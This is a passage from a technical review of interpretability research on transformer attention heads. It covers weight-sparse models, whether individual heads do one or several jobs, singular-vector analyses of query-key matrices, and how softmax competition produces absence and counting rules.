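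In that model, 59% of the value coordinates counted as "selective", meaning they vary with context and are within 0.1 of 0 or 1 on more than half of all tokens. This is a weak test of readability, because a coordinate that switches on at one token in 300 would pass even if those tokens had nothing in common. The coordinates also exceeded 0.9 on only 0.1% of tokens, so they rarely indicate clearly that a feature is present. About half of the selective coordinates that the paper inspected across several designs had an obvious meaning. One responded to "everyone", "users" and "politicians", and another to "body", "mind" and "idea".

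The paper also traces one prediction in a model whose MLPs are also designed to be readable. After "It was the best of times, it was the", the model gives "worst" a probability of 0.83. An MLP unit that promotes superlatives adds 2.14 to the logit, and no head adds more than 0.77. One head in layer 9 responds to evaluative words such as "perfect" and "love" and promotes words of approval and rejection. Its function is fairly clear, but it contributes little, so the example doesn't show a prediction that depends on a readable head.

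One version of the model in *The Dual-Stream Transformer* (Kerce and Fox, 2026) computes the values in every layer directly from the token embeddings, so the input side of an OV token table should be exact at any depth. Splitting the residual stream to make this possible raised the loss by about 3%, and limiting how the heads mix raised it by a further 2.5% to 8%, depending on how strict the limit was.

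The evidence that this makes heads readable is limited. In one restricted model, a head attended to the word that a pronoun or description refers to in 48.3% of cases, compared with 25–30% for heads in an ordinary model. Kerce and Fox traced no circuits, and their models were trained on school materials and had at most 29 million parameters.

### Weight-sparse transformers

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) constrain the whole network while training small transformers to write Python code. After every training step, they keep only the largest entries in each weight matrix and set the rest to zero. The share they keep shrinks over the first half of training, until about one weight in 1,000 is left in the sparsest models.

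Individual coordinates matter in a sparse model in a way they don't in an ordinary one, because rotating the sparse model's residual stream would make most of its zero weights nonzero. Training therefore favors keeping each property in a few coordinates, since reading from or writing to a coordinate takes nonzero weights, and the model can have only a limited number of them.

Gao and colleagues measured readability on 20 tasks in which the model chooses between two ways to continue a piece of code. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that could still do it, replacing everything outside the circuit with its average value. The circuits were made up of single neurons and single coordinates of the residual stream, queries, keys and values. At the same overall prediction loss, the circuits in sparse models were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models. When they removed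 only the circuit, performance on the task collapsed.

One circuit closes a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The first MLP writes two numbers at each position j. The number d_j is positive at an opening quotation mark of either kind. The number t_j is positive at a double mark and negative at a single one. A head in layer 10 reads d_j as its key and t_j as its value, while its query at the final position n is roughly a constant c. Leaving out scaling,

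s_nj ≈ c d_j, and the output is ≈ Σ_j A_nj t_j.

The head attends to the opening mark and copies its type to the end of the text. The circuit has 12 nodes and 9 non-zero weights. Within it, the head uses one query-key coordinate and one value coordinate, so W_QK and W_OV both reduce to rank 1, and a person can follow the computation by hand.

To check whether the query is constant, Gao and colleagues fixed it at one value across all their training data. This raised the loss about 18% as much as removing the head's output did. So the simple description accounts for most of what the head contributes, including on text unrelated to the task.

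Another circuit determines whether the model closes one square bracket or two. A head in layer 2 attends about equally to every position, and its value is positive at each opening bracket. Its output is therefore the average number of opening brackets per token, which the model uses as a measure of nesting depth. A later head uses this number as its query and promotes a double closing bracket only when the number is large enough.

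This explanation predicts that the model can mistake a nested list in a long text for a flat one, because two opening brackets in 40 tokens give an average of only 0.05, while one in 10 tokens gives 0.1. The complete model did fail on long nested lists, and so did ordinary models of similar ability. An extra bracket in a comment before a flat list made the sparse model treat the list as nested.

A third circuit tracks whether a variable is a set or a string. One head copies the variable's name to the place where the code first assigns it a value. When the name appears again, a later head matches it with that copy and retrieves the type. This is K-composition, as in an induction circuit. Gao and colleagues describe this circuit as only partially interpretable and doubt that anyone could trace it without examples of the task.

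Many of the remaining weights are still hard to explain. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) had a language model write a rule for when a given weight matters. They then removed the weight except where the rule applied, to test whether this preserved the weight's effect on new text. The rules passed this test reliably for 15% of the non-zero weights in Gao and colleagues' model and 10% in another sparse model, compared with 1.5% and 0.4% in two ordinary models. They sampled only MLP weights, so the figures are not direct evidence about attention heads.

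The small circuits may also misrepresent the sparse model itself. Drori (2026), in *Weight Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable yet Unfaithful*, confirmed that sparse models usually have smaller circuits, but then used the same search to find a circuit for an absurd task, predicting "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one. The search found a circuit of about 30 nodes that was right more than 95% of the time, although there is no reason to expect the full model to do this.

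Drori also found a case where the search discarded a head's attention pattern. In the full model, the head attends from the end of the sentence to a name to choose "he" or "she". The circuit keeps none of the head's queries or keys, so the head attends equally everywhere. The circuit still works because the values it kept are close to zero except at names. Someone who studied only the circuit would miss how the model finds the name.

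This fault comes from the search, not from sparse training. Drori replaced the removed parts with zeros, and suspects that using averages, as Gao and colleagues did, would have given larger but more faithful circuits. The bracket explanation is also better supported because its predictions held in the complete model.

### Do readable models work like ordinary ones?

Even a correct account of a sparse model may not apply to other models. If a sparse model closes quotation marks with one head, an ordinary model might do so with twenty, in a way that has no short description. This is a serious problem for people who want to learn how existing models work, but not for those who intend to use the readable model itself, as *Legible-by-Construction* proposes.

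Sparse training that starts from a trained model preserves less of the original computation than one might expect. Draye and colleagues compared the most important heads in GPT-2 before and after sparse training, on the name task and on a task about choosing a later year. About 40–50% of the heads were the same. The overlap for individual connections was 5–10%, compared with 2–5% for randomly paired heads. They don't regard this as a failure, because they aim to reorganise the computation into simpler pathways. But because the overlap is low, the nine copying heads in sparse GPT-2 can't simply be taken to represent the 61 in the original.

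Gao and colleagues tried to connect a sparse model to an ordinary one more directly. They trained the sparse model together with bridges that translate between the two models' residual streams before every attention layer and every MLP. They also trained for hybrids to work, with one model running the layers up to some point and the other running the rest.

They tested the bridges on a four-layer ordinary model. In its sparse partner, they found a coordinate for the type of quotation mark, changed it from double to single, and translated the change back to the ordinary model. The ordinary model became much more likely to close the string with a single quotation mark. A similar change to a coordinate for lines that should end in a colon had a weaker effect.

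So a readable coordinate in the sparse model can correspond to a direction that controls the ordinary model. The experiment doesn't show that the two models' heads work alike, because the bridges connect the residual streams between layers, and inside a layer the ordinary model could divide the work among its heads differently. The shared mistake on long lists is some evidence that both kinds of model average over brackets, but different mechanisms could fail on the same texts.

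### Scale

Of these methods, only sparse post-training has worked on a model with billions of parameters. It also seems to preserve the ability to find information in long texts. In a preliminary test with a context of 8,192 tokens, a one-billion-parameter Llama model retrieved a hidden sentence 91.9% of the time with sparse attention and 91.8% without. But Draye and colleagues traced features only in GPT-2, because training the necessary tools for OLMo would have required too many resources. They have shown that circuits are smaller in OLMo, the larger model, but not that the function of each head in those circuits can be identified.

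Weight-sparse models are much further from practical use. They need 100 to 1,000 times the computing power of ordinary models of the same ability, partly because current chips are built to multiply dense blocks of numbers and gain little from scattered zeros. Gao and colleagues had trouble keeping models readable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) reports that a moderate increase in width can make up for extreme sparsity, but it makes the MLPs sparse and leaves attention unchanged.

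Gao and colleagues hope to build readable models about as capable as GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, and to look for patterns that recur in larger ordinary models. They don't expect to train frontier models this way. They also suggest bridging a sparse model to a frontier model on a narrow range of texts, such as those where the frontier model refuses a request or deceives someone. This would take far less computing than explaining everything the frontier model does, but the bridges would have to work on behaviour much more complicated than closing a quotation mark.

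## Does one head do one job?

The simplest account of a model's attention layers would give each head one label, which would be accurate only if each head did one job. Researchers call such a head monosemantic and a head with several unrelated jobs polysemantic. A study of a single task can't distinguish the two, because it only shows what the head does for that task.

### A census of GPT-2 small

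In 2024, Kissane and colleagues used their SAEs to inspect all 144 heads of GPT-2 small. For each head, they took the ten features that drew on it most heavily, and one person judged whether those features were related. In 14 heads, all ten were related. Eight more heads had only one or two exceptions, and in another four the features fell into exactly two groups. They concluded that over 90% of the heads do at least two tasks.

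They confirmed this for head 10.2, whose features involved both copying whole numbers and completing web addresses. They wrote prompts for each task and zeroed the heads of layer 10 one at a time. On both tasks, zeroing 10.2 raised the loss clearly more than zeroing the layer's other heads did.

The 90% figure uses a strict standard, since it includes the eight heads with only one or two exceptions. It also depends on how one groups the features. All ten features of head 5.10 raise the probability of words that suit the subject of the text. The team listed this head as polysemantic because the subjects were unrelated, but noted that one could also call it a general context head. On the other hand, ten features is a small sample, and a head that looks monosemantic may have another job outside its top ten.

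Chris Olah had raised the same difficulty in an online exchange about induction heads. If a neuron described as detecting golden retrievers turns out to respond to floppy ears on several breeds of dog, the description was wrong, but the neuron had one job all along. Olah thought that findings that induction heads do more than the textbook rule mostly refine the description of a single job, though he considered it quite possible that these heads also do a little unrelated work.

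This argument has a limit, because any head counts as monosemantic if its description is vague enough. For example, "promotes words that suit the context" covers most of what a language model does. Saying that a head has one job is useful only if the description covers what the head does and rules out most of what it doesn't do.

Two heads in layer 5 of GPT-2 small are both induction heads, but a more specific description of each predicts a difference that the shared label doesn't. From the SAE features, Kissane and colleagues guessed that head 5.5 needs only one matching token, while head 5.1 relies on a longer match. They then altered texts so that only one token still matched. Head 5.1's attention to the expected token fell from about 0.55 to 0.05, while head 5.5's stayed at about 0.45.

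### A head with three jobs

Luger and colleagues studied individual heads of Claude Haiku 3.5 over a broad range of text. Earlier work had identified one of these heads, in an early layer, as one of several that track line width. When a text has fixed-width lines, this head attends from each line break to the previous one and computes the line's length, using character counts from heads in the previous layer.

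Most of its other activity fell into two further groups. In one, it attends from the second part of a split word to the first, as from "ability" to "interpret". In the other, it attends from the last three digits of a year to the "1" before them. Few examples fell outside the three groups.

A head can represent different tokens in similar ways, so the three behaviours might really be one. To check, Luger and colleagues collected the head's queries, keys and outputs for the pairs of tokens that gave the largest outputs. They then used principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the few directions along which a set of vectors varies most. The three behaviours formed separate clusters in the queries, the keys and the outputs.

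They treat such plots as a source of hypotheses, not as a test. The directions with the most variation may have no effect on the attention score, and plots of queries and keys also depend on the arbitrary choice of basis R. Plots of outputs don't depend on R, because outputs lie in the residual stream. But separate outputs don't prove that a head does separate jobs, since an ordinary copying head also writes different vectors for different tokens.

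The features that interact most strongly with a "year" feature in this head's QK matrix are all about years, so part of the matrix seems to be used only for years. Together with the attention patterns, this is good evidence that the head is polysemantic.

Even so, nobody has a complete description of any of the three jobs. The description of the job involving years, for example, covers only 1000 to 1986, the unexpected cutoff noted earlier.

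### A head with one broad job

An earlier study of multiple-choice questions by Kamath and colleagues found a head that carried the label of the correct answer to the output. That can't be its main job, because such questions are rare in ordinary text. When Luger and colleagues examined this answer-selection head, its attention patterns were hard to interpret and PCA gave one continuous cloud with no clusters, almost the opposite of the results for the line-width head.

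The features were more helpful. In every example they checked, the OV side copied whatever content was stored at the attended token. The features that the QK side matched varied with the text. In a multiple-choice question, it matched "about to answer a multiple-choice question" with "correct answer". In a text that asks for a sentiment label and in a dialogue between two speakers, it matched entirely different features. In each case, though, a key-side feature marked some content as relevant, and a query-side feature indicated that the model was about to produce content with that mark.

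One could describe the head as doing one job, repeating the content that is about to matter, or as doing many small jobs that share a template. To choose between these descriptions, the researchers passed the "correct answer" feature through the head's key weights and looked for other features that the weights mapped to similar vectors. The closest ones also meant roughly "this is the relevant content", but in settings unrelated to multiple choice. These features are nearly perpendicular to each other in the residual stream, and become similar only after the key weights are applied. The same was true on the query side.

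If two features produce the same key, every query scores them equally, so for this head they are one feature. That supports the idea that the head has a single job. Luger and colleagues' best guess is that the head is monosemantic, but they looked at only a handful of examples and say they aren't fully convinced. They measured closeness by cosine similarity between keys, which again depends on the choice of R. They also have no description of the head's job precise enough to check against new text, so it is hard to say what would count as a counterexample.

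### The city that doesn't belong

Their last case was a head in the middle layers whose strongest queries and keys were mostly places, along with some names of people and teams. Its attention did not fit the obvious guess that it links things that belong together. It attended to the basketball player Jason Kidd from "Knicks" but not from "Nets", the team he is best known for playing for. In sentences the researchers wrote, it attended from "Madrid" to Messi, who never played for Real Madrid, and not to Modrić, who did. From "Europe" it attended to Zambia, the only country in the list outside Europe.

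They then wrote 185 sentences, each listing five cities and claiming that all were in a certain country, when one was foreign. In 98% of the sentences, the country's name attended more to the foreign city than to any of the other four. If the head's attention didn't depend on which countries the cities were in, this would happen about 20% of the time.

The head's queries and keys show how this works. In the residual stream, countries and their own cities point in somewhat similar directions, with a mean cosine similarity of +0.17 after subtracting averages. The mean similarity between the head's queries for countries and its keys for cities is −0.47 for the countries' own cities and +0.01 for foreign cities. So the head lowers the scores of the cities that fit and barely changes the score of the foreign one. This shifts attention to the foreign city because the weights must sum to one. For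 example, if each of the four domestic cities scores −2 and the foreign city scores 0, the foreign city gets 1/(1 + 4e^(−2)), or about 65%, of the attention that goes to the five.

Luger and colleagues call this same-set suppression. The 98% result shows that it is real, but the rule doesn't predict well what the head does on ordinary text. Some of the head's top examples don't involve places at all. In others, it attends between places in the same region, with no odd one out. The earlier Ivory Coast example fits only loosely, because there the odd country was the one attending, whereas in the test sentences the country attends to the odd city. Once the three jobs of the line-width head were known, they were easy to recognise in many texts. For this head, the researchers think they have found part of what it does with places, but they can't cleanly separate that part from the rest.

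A head can therefore follow a rule almost perfectly on sentences written to test that rule, even if the rule isn't its job. We can't yet tell whether the rest of its behaviour is a second job or part of a broader one that nobody has described.

### Why one head has room for several jobs

Researchers often explain polysemantic neurons by superposition, in which a model spreads features over several neurons. Luger and colleagues point out that a head can be polysemantic without superposition.

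An MLP neuron computes one number a and writes a·w, where w is a fixed direction. If the neuron is active for both cats and cars, a later layer that reads w can't distinguish them without also using other neurons. The meaning is then spread over several neurons, which is superposition by definition.

A head writes to many directions. Suppose that

W_QK = p_1 r_1^T + p_2 r_2^T and W_OV = o_1 v_1^T + o_2 v_2^T,

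where the p's are perpendicular to each other, and likewise the r's, o's and v's. If the attending position contains p_1 and an earlier one contains r_1 and v_1, the head attends there and writes o_1. If they contain p_2, r_2 and v_2 instead, it writes o_2. A later layer that reads only o_1 never notices the second job. A head in GPT-2 small has 64 dimensions on each side, so in principle it has room for 64 jobs of this size.

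The jobs share a single attention pattern, so they can interfere with each other. If the position that contains r_1 also contains v_2, the first job's match makes the head write o_2 as well. If one position contains both p_1 and p_2, the two matches compete for the same attention. Sharing a head therefore causes little interference when the jobs rarely come up together. The line-width head's jobs seem to rarely come up together, because the last three digits of a year are neither a line break nor the end of a long word.

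A polysemantic head may also be in superposition with other heads, if one of its jobs is spread over several heads. Luger and colleagues haven't determined whether this is true of the line-width head.

### The dispute about neurons

The comparison with neurons has become less secure. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that MLP neurons provide as sparse a set of features as SAEs do. In October 2026, Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, published *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, which argues, as a working hypothesis, that the field misread its best-known examples of mixed neurons. One of the essay's main cases is the image model InceptionV1. Early researchers found almost no interpretable neurons in its last layer, but with later improvements to the architecture, and the same size and training data,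 99–100% of the neurons in that layer are easy to interpret.

In November, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) reported that neurons in language models are sparse and predictable and can be described concisely. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) replied with measurements on 23 open models. Larger models need more neurons per token, but a smaller share of their total. The largest Gemma 3 model needs about twenty times as many per token as the smallest.

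The most useful of these studies for thinking about heads, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), looks at what neurons write instead of what activates them. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B promotes "John" both for a question about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and for a question about who wrote the fourth Gospel. Judged only by what activates it, this neuron would seem to mix unrelated concepts. In the cases Shone and Dunlap sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. A neuron may still contribute different concepts in different texts, for example when its activation is positive in one and negative in another.

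None of this work counts the jobs of attention heads, but it suggests that the count depends on whether one starts from a unit's triggers or its effects. The answer-selection head has many unrelated triggers and one effect, copying, so counting by triggers would make it look as polysemantic as the line-width head.

### When singular vectors are features

Jobs are also hard to count because nobody knows how big one is. If every job matched a single query feature with a single key feature, W_QK would be a sum of rank-1 pieces, and we could list them. The singular value decomposition gives such a list, W_QK = Σ_k σ_k u_k v_k^T, but it does so for any matrix, even a random one, so we need a reason to think that the u's and v's mean something.

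Franco and colleagues provide one with their alignment theorem. Let the columns of X be all the features that can occur on the query side, and the columns of Y all those on the key side. The head should respond to one pair, x_1 and y_1. The best QK matrix is then

W_QK = α (XX^T)^(−1) x_1 y_1^T (YY^T)^(−1),

where α is a positive number. This has rank 1, and its query-side singular vector is proportional to (XX^T)^(−1) x_1. That is the direction that responds to x_1 while responding as little as possible to the other features.

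The direction the formula gives can differ from that of x_1. For two features in a plane, x_1 = (1, 0) and x_2 = (0.6, 0.8), the formula gives (1, −0.75). The dot product of this direction with x_1 is 1 and with x_2 is 0, so it detects the first feature and ignores the second. But it lies about 37 degrees away from x_1. The exact alignment reported earlier requires features spread evenly in all directions, which makes XX^T a multiple of the identity matrix.

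The theorem proves a little less than it seems to, because the rank of 1 is part of its assumption. The head has to learn the attention pattern of the rank-1 matrix above, and the proof shows that no other W_QK can reproduce that pattern. The toy model is better evidence that alignment develops by itself, because its targets come from the features.

In the toy model, each token is a sum of randomly chosen features of varying strength. The model learns a direction for every feature and must be able to recover the strengths from the sum. At the same time, a head must learn to attend according to the target scores

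Σ_i Σ_j T_ij f_i g_j,

where f_i and g_j are the strengths of feature i at the query position and feature j at the key position, and T_ij is how much that pair should count.

As described earlier, the head's singular vectors came to align with the features it had to match, the most important first. In one run of 10,000 steps, the query-side vector for the strongest pair settled at about step 1,500, and the next one kept moving until about step 4,000.

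A head makes mistakes when it has more pairs to match than dimensions, because the weakest pairs then share a singular vector. If the pairs (a, b) and (c, d) share one, a also matches d. The singular vectors of such a head could therefore show its main jobs correctly but merge the minor ones.

The weakest point in the argument is that real features aren't spread evenly. A second theorem allows for some unevenness, using a measure that is 0 for perfectly even features and must stay below ½. If both sides are equally uneven, the theorem rules something out only when the measure is below about 0.11. For SAE features in GPT-2 small, the measure ranges from 10 to 55 depending on the layer, so the theorem guarantees nothing about that model.

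Franco and colleagues respond with an experiment that fixed the toy model's features in place and stretched them along one random direction. Even when the unevenness was close to the highest in GPT-2, the average cosine similarity between a feature and its best-matching singular vector stayed above 0.75. This is less reassuring than it sounds, because the toy model has only ten dimensions, and a random direction in ten dimensions already has a cosine similarity of about 0.6 with the nearest of ten perpendicular axes. Multiplying the singular vector by XX^T undoes the distortion and gives a clearly better match, but in a real model one would first have to estimate that matrix.

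### Few directions at a time, many in total

Researchers can't check the alignment directly in a real model, so they test whether a few singular vectors account for where a head attends in each case. The idea goes back to Franco and Crovella (2024), in *Sparse Attention Decomposition Applied to Circuit Tracing*. They ran GPT-2 small on 256 prompts for the name-copying task and looked at every case where a head placed more than half of its attention on one token other than the first. Usually 20 or fewer of the 64 terms in each score accounted for it, and often just two or three did. The terms that mattered varied with the text.

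Franco and colleagues refined the test by subtracting the average score of the competing tokens, because a head can attend strongly to a token only by scoring it above the others. They tested GPT-2 on 128 prompts and found that most of the heads they examined needed few terms. The finding that one to four terms are typically enough in Pythia-160M comes from 12 heads and a single prompt.

Both papers count terms in a way that favours low numbers. The 2026 count is the size of the smallest set of terms whose sum reaches the total. If the terms are 5, 4, −4 and −3, the total is 2. The first term alone reaches it, so the count is one, although all four terms are large. Franco and Crovella's rule for separating signal from noise gives the same answer. The 2026 paper also has a measure based on the absolute size of each term, which doesn't have this flaw. By this measure, which the rotation test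 described earlier used, the scores in Pythia still came to depend on fewer terms as training went on.

The largest terms often came from the smallest singular values, so the strongest directions in a matrix aren't necessarily the ones that a head uses. Sanyal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *SVD-Attention*, confirmed this on a larger scale while measuring how many directions heads use over a whole dataset. They scored each direction by

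σ_k √(var_q · var_k),

where the two variances measure how much tokens differ along u_k on the query side and along v_k on the key side. If all the keys have the same value along a direction, it raises or lowers every score equally and has no effect on attention, however large σ_k is.

They tested this on RoBERTa, a model related to BERT, by deleting the directions with the lowest scores. In the last four layers, keeping an average of 29 of each head's 64 directions lowered the F1 score on a test of answering questions about a passage only from 83.01 to 82.85. The same rule did much more harm elsewhere in the model, cutting the score to about 52 when applied to the middle four layers. Ranking directions by σ_k alone was worse still. On a second question-answering test, again in the middle layers, that method scored 20.73, compared with 59.77 for the combined measure, even though it kept about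 ten more directions per head.

The formula gives a score of zero to any direction along which the queries all have the same value, even if the keys differ. Such a direction still matters a great deal, because it makes the head favour certain tokens all the time. Kamath and colleagues found that the heads that always lean towards correct answers work partly in this way. Deleting such directions may be one reason why the method did so much damage in the middle layers.

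The two kinds of result are compatible, because a head may use three directions for one choice, three others for the next, and about 30 over a whole dataset. But these figures don't show how many jobs the head has. Ten unrelated jobs with three directions each would produce them, and so would one broad job, like that of the answer-selection head, which matches different features in different texts.

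### Fitting attention with single pairs

If jobs consist of single pairs of directions, one should be able to rebuild a head's attention patterns from such pairs. Jermyn and colleagues tried this with a method that they call QK diagonalization. One encoder turns the head's query at position i into feature strengths a_1(i), a_2(i), and so on. Another turns the key at position j into strengths b_1(j), b_2(j), and so on. Each query feature interacts only with the key feature that has the same number, so the rebuilt score is

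Σ_m a_m(i) b_m(j).

The name comes from the table of interactions between query features and key features, which is nonzero only on its diagonal. Training adjusts the encoders until the softmax of these scores reproduces the head's real attention pattern, and penalties keep most of the strengths at zero.

Such a description is useful only if it needs far fewer active pairs than the head has dimensions, because the singular value decomposition already gives an exact answer with one term per dimension. Jermyn and colleagues struggled to bring the error down to even a quarter of the variation in the patterns with a reasonably small number of active pairs.

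However many features there were in total, about a thousand induction features accounted for nearly all of the effect on the scores. Many were easy to interpret and more interesting than literal copying. Some performed induction on surnames, on words for directions, or on syllables in words that start with C or K. When the researchers trained on all the heads of a layer together, half of the remaining features raised the scores and half lowered them, so they cancelled out.

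The team suspected that a reasonable number of rank-1 pairs can't reproduce attention patterns faithfully, though they couldn't rule out a fault in their training setup. They then moved to features that compare several directions at once, where a_m(i) and b_m(j) are short vectors combined by a dot product.

This is compatible with the sparsity results, which came from heads chosen for their part in one task, on one type of sentence, and concern the score of the token that the head favoured most. QK diagonalization has to reproduce the whole attention pattern, for all tokens and on all kinds of text. Most of the other evidence also suggests that jobs differ in how many dimensions they need. In Lee and colleagues' study, for instance, a single property took between one and ten directions. Luger and colleagues doubt that sums of rank-1 heads can approximate every real head well. They think that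 most jobs might fit in two to six dimensions, which people have interpreted before, but that some may need nearly all of a head's dimensions.

### How much a job moves

The same question arises for W_OV, which determines what a head writes. A skip-trigram such as "keep ... in" followed by "mind" needs only one direction, while copying an arbitrary token needs many. We might therefore expect two distinct kinds of job, those that need few directions and those that need many.

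Jermyn and colleagues looked for these two kinds with their multi-token transcoders. Because each transcoder feature moves only one direction, a job that moves many kinds of information should appear as a cluster of features with nearly the same mixture of the original heads' attention patterns. They clustered the features by mixture, trying many different numbers of clusters. The cluster sizes followed a smooth power law, without the gap they had expected between many tiny clusters and a few big ones. They got the same result with an SAE trained on the value vectors of two layers.

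They concluded that there is no preferred size. General induction moves large parts of the residual stream, but there may also be narrower forms of induction that move less, and relatives of the skip-trigram that move two or three things at a time.

Cluster size is a rough measure of dimension, though. A dictionary can split one direction into several features, or have hundreds of features within the 64 dimensions that a head can write to. The method also can't separate the jobs of a polysemantic head. If the line-width head does three small jobs by itself, the features for all three have the same mixture (that head alone), so they fall into one cluster and look like a single larger job. Some of the smooth spread in sizes could come from heads doing different numbers of unrelated jobs.

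### What would settle it

Luger and colleagues propose a direct test for the line-width head, which is to find weights for three new heads that each do one of its jobs and together reproduce its output. Each new head must also attend only when its own job is needed, because three heads could match the output exactly by each using the original W_QK and dividing W_OV among them. For example, the head for years should be inactive at line breaks, and removing it from the model should damage only the prediction of years.

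The answer-selection head needs a different experiment because its multiple-choice query feature and sentiment key feature never occur together in natural text. Examples therefore can't show whether the two would match. Researchers could add the sentiment feature to an earlier token of a multiple-choice question. If the head attended to that token and copied from it, the head would be doing one job, which is responding to a general mark of relevance. If it didn't, the head would contain a list of separate matches that only look similar to us.

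The most informative way to study the number of dimensions would be to measure how accurately features of different sizes, from one dimension to 64, can rebuild a head's attention patterns over a broad range of text. The total number of active dimensions should stay fixed, so that, for example, twelve one-dimensional pairs are compared with three four-dimensional ones. If most of the improvement came by six dimensions, people could probably learn to interpret the results. But if accuracy kept improving all the way to 64, each of a head's jobs would be too large to describe as a short list of matching features, even after the jobs had been separated.

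## What softmax and position add to the query-key score

How much a head attends from one position to another depends on how well the two match and on the scores for all the other positions, because softmax normalizes the scores together. In most current models, the score itself also changes with the distance between the two positions. An explanation that covers only one pair of feature vectors and a fixed W_QK leaves out both effects.

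### Competition between positions

In the earlier worked example, the head's scores were 0, 3 and 0, and softmax gave the middle token a weight of 0.909. If we insert another token earlier in the text with a score of 4, the exponentials are 1, 20.09 and 1 for the original tokens and 54.60 for the new one. They sum to 76.68, so the middle token's weight falls to 20.09 / 76.68, or about 0.26, even though its score and the feature pairs that contribute to it haven't changed.

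The scores of two positions determine the ratio of their weights, since A_ij / A_ik = exp(s_ij − s_ik), but each weight depends on the scores of every position. A head may therefore attend to one token entirely because of the other tokens. For example, the head described by Luger and colleagues singles out a foreign city by lowering the scores of the others.

Competition also lets a one-layer transformer compute things that no set of skip-trigrams can. Suppose that every text consists of A or B, then C or D, then Q. The next token is T after "A C Q" and "B D Q", and F after "A D Q" and "B C Q". Skip-trigrams add one contribution for the first token and another for the second. Call these f and g, measured as the effect on the logit of T minus the logit of F. To get all four cases right, they would have to satisfy

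f(A) + g(C) > 0, f(B) + g(D) > 0, f(A) + g(D) < 0, f(B) + g(C) < 0.

But the two positive sums add up to f(A) + f(B) + g(C) + g(D), and so do the two negative ones, so this is impossible. (A constant contribution from Q doesn't help, because it can be folded into f.)

Two attention heads can do this. From Q, the first head gives B a score of 10, C and D a score of 0, and A and Q a score of −10. It writes nothing when it attends to B, promotes T when it attends to C, and promotes F when it attends to D. If the text starts with A, nearly all the attention goes to C or D, and the head gives the right answer. If the text starts with B, nearly all the attention goes to B, and the head contributes almost nothing. The second head works the same way with A and B swapped and T and F swapped, so it gives the right answer when the text starts with B.

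Every entry in these heads' token tables is accurate, but predicting the output also requires knowing which tokens occur together. The tables show only which tokens attract attention and what the head would write for each. For example, one would read the rule "C ... Q, then T" off the first head, but this rule has no effect whenever B is present.

### Rules about absence and frequency

Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting Rule-Based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers*, turned some of these effects into explicit rules. They trained a separate 2,048-feature SAE on the output of each head in GPT-2 small and tried to state what activates each output feature. For the head's input, they used an existing residual-stream SAE with 24,576 features.

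Let c_k(j) be the strength of input feature f_k at position j. If u is the direction along which an output feature reads the head's averaged value vector, then, leaving out constants and errors, its activation at position i is

max(0, Σ_j A_ij Σ_k c_k(j) val(k)), where val(k) = u^T W_V f_k.

The weights A_ij depend on pairs of features, as in QK attribution. For a query feature q and a key feature k, att(q, k) = f_q^T W_QK f_k measures how strongly q makes the head attend to k, and val(k) measures how much k then promotes the output feature u. If both are positive, they give a skip-gram rule, [k] ... [q] → u, which predicts that u is active when k occurred earlier and q is active now. The single pair "If" ... "then" explains most of the activity of one first-layer feature.

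An absence rule comes from a key feature that attracts more attention than k but doesn't promote the output. Friedman and colleagues illustrate this with a feature that promotes "English" when "speaks" follows a Canadian city other than Montreal. If "Vancouver" is the middle token in the competition example, with a val of 2, and the other tokens have a val of 0, the activation is 0.909 × 2, or about 1.82. Adding "Montreal" with a score of 4 and a val of −0.1 reduces the activation to 0.262 × 2 − 0.712 × 0.1, or about 0.45. Montreal's negative val accounts for only 0.07 of the drop, and the rest comes from the attention Vancouver loses to Montreal.

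In GPT-2 small, for example, one output feature is active on "com" after "://", at the end of a web address, unless "twitter" also appears in the text. The att for "twitter" is 0.097, compared with 0.079 for "://". The val for "twitter" is −0.007, compared with 0.119 for "://", so "twitter" subtracts almost nothing and works by drawing attention away from "://". Someone who looked only at the texts that activate this feature would see many web addresses and have little reason to notice that Twitter was missing.

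Counting rules arise when several tokens share the attention. If n tokens have a val of 1, m tokens have a val of −1, and all have the same score, the activation is (n − m)/(n + m) when n is larger than m, and zero otherwise. A head can also count one type of token against a start marker. Suppose the word "games" has a val of 1, and the marker has a val of zero and an exponentiated score 20 times that of "games". One "games" then gives an activation of 1/21, or about 0.05, and five give 5/25, or 0.20. Friedman and colleagues found a first-layer feature that tends to be more active when "games" has occurred several times, but they isolated only a few examples of counting.

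There are about 600 million possible pairs of input features for each output feature. The researchers kept the 100 key features with the highest val and, for each of these, the 100 query features with the highest att. They then ranked these 10,000 pairs, either by multiplying val by att or by using gradients on a small amount of text. Around 100 skip-gram rules were enough to describe a majority of the output features well. Features in later layers needed more rules, and the rules fit them less well.

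The test was fairly lenient. It measured whether the rules could distinguish texts where a feature was most active from random texts where it was off. Random texts seldom contain "://", "com" and "twitter" together, so a list of rules that leaves out the exception loses hardly any accuracy. Only first-layer rules translate directly into tokens. In later layers, a rule connects SAE features that someone still has to interpret.

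The paper gives several figures for how common distractors such as "twitter" are, and they count different things. According to the abstract, over a quarter of features in the first layer involve absence rules. The introduction says that over a third of skip-gram features have distractors, while the results section says that a majority do, with the share rising in higher layers. All of these figures count features with a possible distractor in the weights. For each output feature, the researchers took its top pair of key and query features and checked whether any other key feature had a higher att with that query and a negative val. This condition is easy to meet, since there are 24,576 candidates and a val of −0.007 is low enough to qualify.

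The figure for actual text is lower. Between 5% and 25% of the examples that contain a feature's skip-gram also contain its distractor, and the output feature is less active in those examples on average. For the first layer, Friedman and colleagues also put one to four copies of the distracting token at the start of texts that contained the skip-gram, and each extra copy lowered the activation further. Any added token takes some attention, so a comparison with neutral words would have strengthened this evidence.

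The rules also assume that one feature at each position determines the match. Friedman and colleagues point out that "then" could match "If" while a second pair of features lowers the score when "If" is far back. Their rules cannot express this balance between content and distance.

### A different W_QK for every distance

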